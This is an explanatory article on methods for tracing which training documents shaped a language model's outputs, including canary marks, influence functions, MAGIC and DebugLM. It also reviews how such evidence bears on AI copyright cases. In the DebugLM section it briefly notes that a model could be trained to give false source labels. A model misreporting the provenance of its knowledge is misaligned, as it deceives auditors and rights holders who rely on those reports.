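| Natural identifiers | 100 different strings, with no added copies | Tens of thousands remained in Dolma, OLMo 7B's heavily filtered training data | None |

Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a crawler of the type used for Common Crawl picks up a trap from an invisible part of a web page. But software that extracts only the visible article would drop the trap, and a developer who knows about traps could filter out meaningless text.

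### Advice for publishers

A publisher that plans ahead should randomly generate several long marks, record a hash of the full list, and spread varied copies over thousands of pages. Different sections of the site should carry different marks, so that a detection also indicates which section the developer used. The *Courier* could also take a set of routine items and randomly select half to run only in print. Those items would be a fair comparison set for dataset inference, provided they never reach the web. Both tests need log-probabilities for text the publisher supplies, and getting them may require a court order if the model is closed.

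A publisher that did not plant marks in advance should first try extraction on its most widely copied articles, then look for random strings unique to its site. If it has only ordinary articles, a collection test can help it decide whether to pay for a lawsuit, but it should not present the flagged articles as proven uses. It should also start planting marks now, because developers keep crawling the web for their next models.

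## Estimating which training examples changed an output

A publisher can prove that a developer trained on its archive without showing that the archive changed anything the chatbot writes. Measuring that influence directly would require retraining the model without the archive and comparing the two models.

Researchers can measure a document's influence by retraining the model without it and comparing the outputs, but this is practical only for small models. Finding the most influential document this way would take one retraining for every document in the corpus. Training-data attribution methods therefore estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Most build on influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to work out how much a single observation affects a result.

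### The influence-function shortcut

Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, the sum of the losses on all examples. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how steeply its loss rises as each weight increases. An ideal training run ends at the lowest total loss, where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero.

If someone removes an example with gradient g, the remaining gradients add up to −g. The weights are no longer at the lowest point, so further training would move them. How far they move depends on the curvature H, also called the Hessian, which describes how quickly the total gradient changes as the weights change. A small shift Δ in the weights changes the total gradient by about HΔ, so the total returns to zero when

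−g + HΔ = 0, which gives Δ = H⁻¹g

This shift in the weights then changes the output:

change in output ≈ (gradient of the output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example)

- The *gradient of the output* shows how much the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, changes with each weight.
- The *inverse curvature*, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into a distance. Where the curvature is high, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place and removing one example moves them little.
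- The *gradient of the example* is the push that the example's own loss exerts on the weights at the end of training.

Influence is this change with the sign reversed, because it compares the model that had the example with the one that did not.

The smallest model has a single weight, θ. Suppose its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the average of the examples, 4. Each example's loss has gradient θ − x and adds 1 to the curvature of the total loss, which is therefore 4. The model's output is θ, so the output's gradient is 1.

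| Number removed | Its gradient | Predicted change (gradient ÷ 4) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.5 | −2 |

Removing the 10 should move the estimate from 4 to 2, but the shortcut gives 2.5 because it divides −6 by the curvature of all four examples, although only three remain. Dividing by 3 gives the correct change of −2. With a million examples, the error would shrink to one part in a million of the true change.

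A more serious problem for large models is that the formula requires the weights to be at a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). Developers usually stop training before that point, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downward, so H may have no inverse or a misleading one. Researchers get around this by adding a constant to the curvature, but the formula then no longer estimates exactly the effect of retraining without the example.

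### Making the calculation feasible

For a model with a billion weights, H is a table with a billion rows and a billion columns. Until 2023, researchers had run influence functions only on models with at most hundreds of millions of weights. That year, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion. Their method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights, the two small tables have 34 million entries in total, compared with about 280 trillion in the layer's full curvature table.

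Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that influence became more abstract as models grew. When a model with 810 million weights solved a math word problem, the most influential passage was unrelated but shared the word "clip" with the problem. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage explained how to solve a similar problem. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query in larger models. A small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage contributed much. Retraining the 52-billion-weight model to check these estimates was not feasible.

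EK-FAC still has to compute the gradient of every candidate example for each new question, which is slow. TRAK, also from 2023, computes the gradients once and stores a compressed version of each. The compression, called random projection, replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random sums. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 4) have a product of 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Adding the two entries of each gives 4 and 6, with a product of 24. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 and −2, with a product of −4. The average of 24 and −4 is 10, the same as the original product. With enough random sums, the products of the short lists come close to those of the full gradients, and the curvature table shrinks too.

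The stored gradients for a large training set still take up a lot of disk space. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier projection method called LoGRA spent 96 percent of its query time loading them. LoRIF arranges each layer's compressed gradient as a table and stores one column and one row whose product approximates the table. A 100-by-100 table then takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. LoRIF also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature.

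For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, LoGRA needed 1,639 gigabytes of storage and 13 minutes to trace 1,000 answers. LoRIF needed 81 gigabytes and 36 seconds, with slightly worse results. With longer random projections, LoRIF did nearly twice as well as LoGRA and still used less than half the storage. Li and colleagues also tested LoRIF on Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, using 3.8 million examples, and the best version took 14 minutes to trace 1,000 answers. These examples were all fine-tuning data. An index of a pretraining corpus would be far larger, and building it would require computing a gradient for every document.

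### Following the training run

All these methods work from the finished model and ignore the order of the training data, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number in turn. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and then 10, it ends at 6.06. Without the 10 it would end at 2.13, so the influence of 10 is 3.94. If 10 comes first, the model ends at 2.75, and the influence of 10 is only 0.63.

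*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) traces the effect of each example through the actual training run. It gives every example a weight of 1 and calculates how the output would change if that weight were slightly lower.

1. The software trains the model in a fixed order and saves its state along the way.
2. It then works backward from the output. At each training step, it calculates how a small change in the weights at that point would have altered the output.
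3. It combines this with the push that each example in the batch gave the weights at that step.
4. For each example, it adds up the results from all the steps.

This gives the exact slope of the output with respect to each example's importance, but predicting the output at an importance of 0 still means extending a straight line. In the example with the average, if 10 has importance w, the weighted average is (6 + 10w) / (3 + w). Its slope at w = 1 is 1.5, so extending the line to w = 0 gives 2.5, while the correct average is 2.

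MAGIC calculates such slopes with a method that *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied to models with up to 2 billion weights. Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC has to repeat the backward run for every output, so tracing a hundred outputs takes as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, while the other two methods need hardly more computation for a hundred outputs than for one.

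The training also has to be "smooth", meaning that a slight change in a training example's importance never changes the result erratically. Many standard training recipes need adjusting to meet this requirement. A simple workaround is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but then MAGIC cannot trace anything to the data from those steps.

### Asking the question in reverse

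Swapping an answer and a training text in the influence formula doesn't change the result, provided that both gradients are gradients of the loss. If training on the *Courier*'s article made the answer about the pump more probable, training on the answer should make the article more probable. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry to trace an answer without computing a gradient for every training text.

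In one method, researchers make two copies of the finished model. They train one copy for ten steps on the answer they want to trace, which makes that answer more probable, and train the other for ten steps in the opposite direction. In both copies, they limit changes to weights that matter a lot for the training data as a whole. They then compute each copy's loss on every training passage and rank the passages by the size of the difference between the two losses.

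They tested this on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of old books. To score a ranking, they trained the original model for one more step on the top passages and measured how much the probability of the output changed. The method's top ten Wikipedia passages changed it by 78 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for passages found by the keyword formula BM25. TrackStar, another projection method, reached 9 percent, no better than random passages. When they used only the top passage, BM25 did best. The method's lead was larger on the books, where the model was imitating a style and shared keywords helped less.

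Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the book model without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages for four generated texts. Each time, the loss on the texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by the competing methods, but four texts is a very small sample. Both the ranking and the main score also ignore the direction of a change, so a passage that makes the answer less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

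Tracing each answer requires two passes over the whole corpus, which the researchers call impractical at industrial scale. Reading a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the two passes would take roughly two thirds as much as training on the corpus once.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random portion of the training data, often 1 percent, retrain the model, and record how much the output changes. They repeat this with many random portions. For each one, they add up the method's estimates for the removed examples to get a predicted change. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the method ranks all the retrained models correctly and about 0 if its predictions are no better than chance.

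The score doesn't measure the size of the errors. In the table of four numbers, every prediction is a quarter too small, but the predictions are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. This matters because, in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, TRAK and EK-FAC predicted changes that were not of the right order of magnitude.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Bergson*, which describes a free software library that includes most of these methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, traced 50 outputs and retrained the model 400 times.

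| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, step by step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, treating the training between them as uniform | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights and full gradients | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final weights and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's lead depends on having the intermediate states of the training run. Developers of open models such as Llama release only the final weights, so outsiders can use MAGIC or SOURCE on these models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

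Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs to trace many outputs. One backward run can trace a weighted mixture of outputs as easily as a single output, so they estimated the influences on all outputs from a smaller number of mixtures. For 500 outputs of a model with 92 million weights, full MAGIC scored 0.995. The score fell to 0.55 with 100 backward runs instead of 500, and to 0.39 with 50. Both scores are still better than those from tracing only some of the outputs, but far below full MAGIC's.

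Gemma 2B, which has about 2 billion weights, is the largest model in these studies with such a score. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned it by training a small add-on, and MAGIC scored 0.97 when they removed 1 percent of the examples. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

Quirke and colleagues made a single comparison on a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its results on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. Li and colleagues could only train the 70-billion-weight Apertus for one extra step on the top examples and ask another model to rate how relevant the examples were. LoRIF's top example scored 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.2 for LoGRA's.

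Scores from different studies are often not comparable, partly because the studies remove different shares of the training data. In Chen and colleagues' test on an image classifier, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share removed rose from 1 to 5 percent. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) removes half the data in its retraining test.

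The *Courier*'s editor also wants to know about one article, whereas these tests remove many examples at once. Li and colleagues tested single removals on GPT-2 with only 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated the training with 50 random seeds to average out chance. LoRIF's estimates correlated at 0.40 with the measured effects. This helps identify which examples tend to matter, but is far too weak to support a claim that a particular article changed an answer.

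### Chance, groups and later training

Repeated training runs give different models, so some of the difference between a model trained with the article and one trained without it is due to chance, and no attribution method can predict that part. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by fixing the seed and the data order, and asking how this particular model would have turned out without the example. That suits the editor, whose complaint is about one chatbot, but it requires a training run that can be repeated exactly. To make a general statement about models trained on this data, researchers would have to average over several seeds, each of which requires more compute.

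Most methods also assume that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members. Taking 10 out of the four numbers lowers the average by 2, and taking out 1 raises it by 1. Under this assumption, taking out both would lower the average from 4 to 3, but it falls to 2.5. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the other examples. Calculating it exactly takes 16 training runs for four examples and more than a million for twenty.

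The formula also treats training as minimizing a single loss. But each stage of a chatbot's training has its own objective, and the later stages move the weights away from where pretraining left them. MAGIC could in principle follow a model through all the stages if the developer had saved the intermediate states. However, its retraining scores on language models come only from fine-tuning, and the *Courier*'s article would most likely have been part of the pretraining data.

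### When many documents state the same fact

A method that correctly estimates the effect of removing a single document will give a low score to the *Courier*'s story and to each of its forty rewrites, and may rank unrelated documents above them.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how badly this affects the rankings. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents ranked in the top N. TRAK found about 90 percent of the documents when each fact had one, but less than 10 percent when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were easy to search for.

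The researchers trace much of the problem to the way the loss works. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

After a model has been trained on a fact fifty times, it assigns a probability p close to 1 to the words that state it. At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p multiplies the gradient from those words by 0.01. Most of the score then comes from the rest of the document, which the model predicts less well.

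Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a hard test with 50 documents per fact and many irrelevant documents phrased like the question, these changes raised the share of relevant documents that a simple gradient comparison found from 1 percent to 100 percent. They also removed top-ranked documents from a separate collection of real facts and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8 percent when they used TRAK's original ranking and by 40 percent when they used the new one.

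The corrected score leaves out a factor that was part of the actual training, so it no longer estimates the effect of removing one document. It is better at finding the group of documents that the model learned a fact from together. For a story with forty rewrites, finding the group is more useful, and the result can be confirmed by removing the whole group.

### Influential texts that do not state the fact

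Even when a fact isn't repeated, the most influential texts often don't contain it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as Paris and France. They then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both names, and without most of those that mentioned only one, except where the name was very common. They studied the 261 facts that only the first model learned, since it must have learned them from the removed sentences.

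The researchers used a close relative of EK-FAC to rank the most influential sentences for each fact. Across all facts, only 19 percent of the top ten sentences contained both names in the fact, and another 66 percent contained just one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers think ranked highly because a scaling step favors very short texts. They cite similar results for larger models. In one study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

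Some of this may be real influence. A model that has read thousands of sentences about Paris is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a French city, and sentences that name only one of the two are much more common. The method may also be ranking the wrong sentences. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart, because the researchers removed all the sentences together without testing whether the highly ranked ones mattered individually.

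The methods were better at finding the source of some grammatical patterns. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern, and many of the others contained something related, as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

An influence score is therefore poor evidence that a document contains the chatbot's claim. If a tool listed the *Courier*'s article as influential, the editor would still have to read it to see whether it mentions the eleven days. A text search is the better way to find documents that state a fact.

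### Training a model to name its sources

A developer could also build tracing into the model from the start. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to name the dataset behind each of its answers. They give every dataset a label, and the model learns from each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the dataset's label follows the answer. Training minimizes

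loss = ordinary loss + β × loss on the labeled version

where β sets how much the labels count. Users who don't add the marker see only the answer, while a developer who adds it also gets a label. A developer can also name a dataset in the prompt, and the model then refuses almost all questions related to that dataset while still answering the rest.

The researchers tried this on two models with 8 billion weights each, using five datasets on invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous technical knowledge. They trained the models on the last dataset in a second stage, using reinforcement learning. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right label about 96 percent of the time.

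This is less impressive than it sounds, because the five datasets are about very different things. The researchers also trained a separate model with 1 billion weights to predict the dataset from the text, and it was right 98 to 99 percent of the time. That model didn't help write the answers, so its predictions were based entirely on what kind of text they were. DebugLM's labels could be produced the same way, in which case they would show which dataset an answer resembles.

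Mo and colleagues ran further tests to support their argument that the labels reflect where the model's knowledge came from. The labels stayed accurate when the model could answer only with a single letter, while methods that compare the answer with the training data failed. But the model could still use the whole question to choose a label. In another test, the models labeled newly worded questions about the invented authors with 100 percent accuracy. All of those questions came from one dataset, so a model that always gave that dataset's label would also have scored 100 percent. In a harder version, each of 199 invented authors had a separate label. DebugLM beat the text-matching methods there too, though an author's name in the question would often be enough to identify the label.

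The researchers tested DebugLM on questions that required facts from two sources. They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a success if both correct labels appeared among them, even if wrong labels appeared too. DebugLM succeeded by this measure more than 99 percent of the time, but its answers were correct only 20 to 30 percent of the time. DebugLM is probably basing its labels on the question, since it can name the right sources even when its answer is wrong.

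A fairer test would take similar documents, such as articles from one newspaper, and randomly assign half to one label and half to another. The topic would then give no clue to the label, so a model could do better than 50 percent only if it had learned which documents carried which label. To show influence, the developer would also need to retrain without one of the labeled datasets and check whether the answers that had carried its label changed more than the others. The tests should include questions that the model can answer from its pretraining data, which had no labels in this study, to see how often it names a dataset that did not influence the answer.

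The method cannot help with existing models, and Mo and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false labels. For example, a developer accused of using the *Courier*'s articles could label them as licensed news. An outsider could rely on the labels only if the developer had committed, before training, to a signed list of each document's label and had let an independent auditor run the tests.

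## Tracing as evidence in copyright disputes

Proving that her article influenced the chatbot's answer about the pump would not by itself give the *Courier*'s editor a copyright case. Copyright protects how a writer expresses something, not the facts, so anyone may repeat that the pump was out for eleven days. She would have to show that someone copied her reporter's wording, and she could still lose if a legal exception allowed the copying. Influence, the hardest of the five claims to measure, therefore matters less in court than inclusion, memorization and resemblance.

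*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than one hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. Most challenge the training, and a growing number concern the models' outputs.

### Four things to prove

A court may have to decide up to four issues, and evidence that settles one of them can be useless for the others.

| Issue | Traces that bear on it | Traces that help little |
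|---|---|---|
| The developer copied the work for training | A match in the training corpus, download or crawler logs, long word-for-word outputs | A membership score for a single document |
| The weights contain a copy | Extraction, or the probability of the true continuation | Inclusion, since a model cannot reproduce most of the texts it trained on |
| An output reproduces protected expression | A comparison of the output with the work, plus evidence that the model had the work from training or retrieval | Influence scores |
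| No exception applies | Records of how the developer got its copy and whether the owner had objected, and evidence of lost sales | Most tests on the model itself |

The developer often has the burden of proof on the last issue. In the United States, the main exception is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying depending on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work. A defendant who relies on fair use has to prove it.

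American courts also accept indirect evidence of copying. A claimant can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are more alike than coincidence would explain. Evidence that the work was in the training data, or that the system retrieved it, can establish access. The claimant must then rely on the resemblance between the texts, which a common source could also explain, as the water board's press release might for the *Courier*.

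*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* shows how a court can test for copying when two texts draw on the same source. Thomson Reuters writes headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court judgments. Ross, a startup, trained a legal search tool on questions that a contractor's lawyers had written with the headnotes at hand. The questions and headnotes were bound to be similar because they concerned the same judgments. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared each question with the matching headnote and judgment. Where the question was clearly closer to the headnote than to the judgment, he found that Ross had copied the headnote, and he ruled against Ross on 2,243 headnotes. The case went on to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, so his method matters more here than the result. The *Courier*'s editor could likewise check whether the chatbot's wording is closer to her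 article or to the press release.

### Where the books came from

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could also scan printed books it bought. But he refused to extend fair use to the more than seven million pirated copies that the company had downloaded and kept as a permanent library, including books it might never train on.

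The authors did not claim that Claude had given its users any infringing text. Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had kept compressed copies of their books, and he still ruled that the training was fair use. An extraction experiment therefore would not have changed that part of the ruling.

The main evidence in the case against Anthropic was a list of downloaded files. When Judge Alsup let the case proceed as a class action, he limited it to two pirate libraries whose catalogs identified the books well enough, and excluded Books3 because its records were poorer. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A book qualified if it was among the downloaded files and its owner had registered the copyright in time, whether or not Anthropic had trained on it. Testing the finished model could not have produced the list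 of files, because a book that is downloaded but never used in training leaves no trace in the weights.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor. Lemley and Cooper note that he also found training to be fair use, but stressed that the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Meta's expert had tried to extract the authors' books from Llama and never obtained more than 50 words from any of them, so the authors could not argue that readers would use Llama to avoid buying the books.

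Richard Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Researchers could extract almost none of his novel *Sandman Slim* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They could extract much more of the first Harry Potter book, so J. K. Rowling would have had much stronger evidence.

Plaintiffs who claim that a model's outputs infringe their copyright need examples of those outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a court dismissed the claim that everything a model writes is an infringing adaptation of the books it trained on. The New York Times attached to its complaint a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of the articles into the prompts. This is a weak argument against memorization, since the prompts did not contain the text that the model added. It is a better argument that ordinary users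 would rarely see such passages. In 2025 a judge let the claim about similar outputs go ahead.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether an AI model itself contains copies of works used to train it. One was the Munich Regional Court, where GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and ChatGPT produced them largely intact in response to simple requests. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, so the model must have stored them. It held that storing them in the model's weights was a reproduction, and that OpenAI, rather than the user, was responsible for the outputs.

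EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has objected. The Munich court held that this exception covers copies made to analyze the lyrics, but not model weights from which someone can recover the lyrics.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model's weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not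 one, because they had never contained any of Getty's photographs.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark on them, and the judge in Getty Images v Stability AI found limited trademark infringement for that reason. The watermark was good evidence that the training data had included Getty's pictures, but it did not show that the weights stored any particular photograph.

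The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts had very different evidence before them. In Munich, the model reproduced the lyrics when prompted for them. In London, Getty did not contend that the model's weights stored its photographs, and it had also dropped its claim about outputs.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court considered six compositions and found four kinds of infringement: copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in a model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and producing the outputs. The court devoted 30 pages to fair use in assessing the American training. It found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions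 and therefore had no lawful access to the songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

All of these rulings come from courts of first instance. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

### How easy must extraction be?

In the Suno case, the Munich court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail through compression but still counts as a copy. The comparison is only partly helpful, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, whereas a model may produce a memorized text once in three tries or once in a million.

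American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary with a machine. A DVD meets this definition although nobody can see the film by looking at the disc. A model's weights on a disk are also a material object, and a computer can run them. According to Lemley and Cooper, American courts have not yet decided whether a text is "fixed" in an object that produces it only with some probability. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation simply because it trained on copyrighted works.

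A. Feder Cooper, who worked on many of the extraction studies, and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. By their definition, a model has memorized a text if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text. Their argument has three steps:

1. Memorization happens during training, through choices the developer makes, and the text is in the weights from then on.
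2. What users do cannot change that. Someone who extracts the text with a clever prompt reveals a copy that was already there.
3. Filters and other parts of the service affect whether the text appears in answers, but not whether the weights contain it.

Two years later, Cooper and the law professor Mark Lemley reached a narrower conclusion. They expect courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They point out that the weights store statistical relationships rather than files, and that copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They find little help in the statute or earlier cases. They also call the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented the defendants in several of these lawsuits,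 including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients in July 2026.

The two positions agree about most texts. Under both, a substantial passage that a model continues exactly in one try out of seven counts as a copy, and a text that left only a faint statistical trace does not. They can differ over texts in between, such as one that appears once in a hundred thousand tries, or only after the user has supplied half of it. Such a text would count as a copy under "possible" but probably not under "straightforward", although neither word sets a numerical threshold.

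The functional approach fits the evidence that claimants can present, and it would explain why GEMA won and Getty lost. Its weakness is that a model's legal status could change even if the model stays the same. If someone publishes a better extraction method next year, weights that don't count as containing a copy of a novel today would count as containing one then. The broader view avoids this problem because a better method only reveals a copy that was already there. But it is harder to apply, since a failed extraction doesn't rule out that a better attempt would succeed.

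Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data matters a great deal for companies that release those weights. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads the model receives that copy, even if the company's own chatbot filters its output. The novelist could also sue in a country where the developer did no training, as Getty tried to do. The developer might still have a defense, because Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use even though he assumed that its models contained copies.

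### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the claimant sued over two kinds of use but had evidence of only one. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023, one of its sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarize the article and named the website.

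Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, holding 1,000 cubic meters of water, and reported criticism of the plan. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters. Because so much of the answer was invented, it is poor evidence that the chatbot had the article's text as input, and even weaker evidence that the model had memorized it.

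The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions about how to interpret EU law, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. In such cases an advocate general, an independent adviser to the Court, often proposes a ruling before the judges deliberate. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on November 3, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to reject the questions about training and answer the other two.

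The Court answers such questions only if the national court needs the answers to decide its case. Szpunar concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, so a ruling on training would be hypothetical. His second reason was that training is not an "online use" of the articles. Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, which is separate from copyright, and it does not claim copyright in the articles. On that view, proof that Google had trained on the articles would not have been enough for the Court to answer the training questions.

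For retrieval, by contrast, Szpunar presumed that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users. In his view, fetching a page to answer a question counts as an online use, so the questions about the chatbot's answers were relevant to the dispute. His presumption was enough to make those questions admissible, but Google's run-time logs would be better evidence of what the chatbot fetched.

Legal scholars had warned that the case was poorly suited to a ruling on training. The European Copyright Society called the Hungarian court's request "factually murky", and Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* described the link between the training question and the facts as "spurious at best". Hong reported for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing pressed Google's lawyers on memorization. Google conceded that it could not completely rule out memorization, but said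 there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

Szpunar also discusses training, for completeness, and concludes that it involves reproducing works but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, which rules out using pirate sites or getting around technical barriers. They must also respect objections that software can read, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit. For publishers who want to check whether a developer obeyed, Szpunar points to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. This is optimistic, because by August no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

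In this part of the opinion, Szpunar discusses the trained model under its own heading, separately from the training process. Verfassungsblog (2025) had identified the model as one of the three main issues in the case, alongside training and output. But the Court can decide this dispute without taking a view on the weights, and Szpunar warns that on hypothetical matters he will "sometimes express a provisional view only". The opinion therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Munich and London, and the Court may well rule without addressing it.

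### Which chatbot answers may infringe

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out Szpunar's test for the answers. The publisher's right does not cover the facts in an article. An answer can infringe it in two situations:

- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on scraping.
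- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

If such wording appears systematically in answers, the chatbot provider normally also infringes the publisher's right to decide who makes the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers consent by leaving their articles open to everyone. Rijo adds that paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful, but Like Company's example probably fails the test.

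Under this test, the *Courier*'s editor could not object to an answer that mentions a chlorine pump and eleven days. She might have a claim if the chatbot fetched her article and retold it in the same order, with the reporter's comparisons and phrasing. To prove it, she would need the answer, the article and some evidence that the chatbot fetched the page, such as an entry in her website's server logs. This evidence is far easier to obtain than evidence about training, so cases about retrieval may move faster.

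The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but have not announced when they will rule. Cornelißen notes that the Court often follows such opinions. The Hungarian court will then decide the dispute in line with the Court's ruling, which will also bind other national courts that face the same questions.

### Paying creators by influence

Some researchers would rather see creators paid for their contribution than argue over infringement. Wührl and colleagues mention a proposal for developers to divide the money using Shapley values, which average how much a creator's work adds to a model across every possible subset of the training data. Creators whose work improved a model would earn more without having to find a copied sentence, and would have a reason to keep publishing. Wührl and colleagues warn that creators who get nothing in return will contribute less, which would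 eventually hurt AI companies too.

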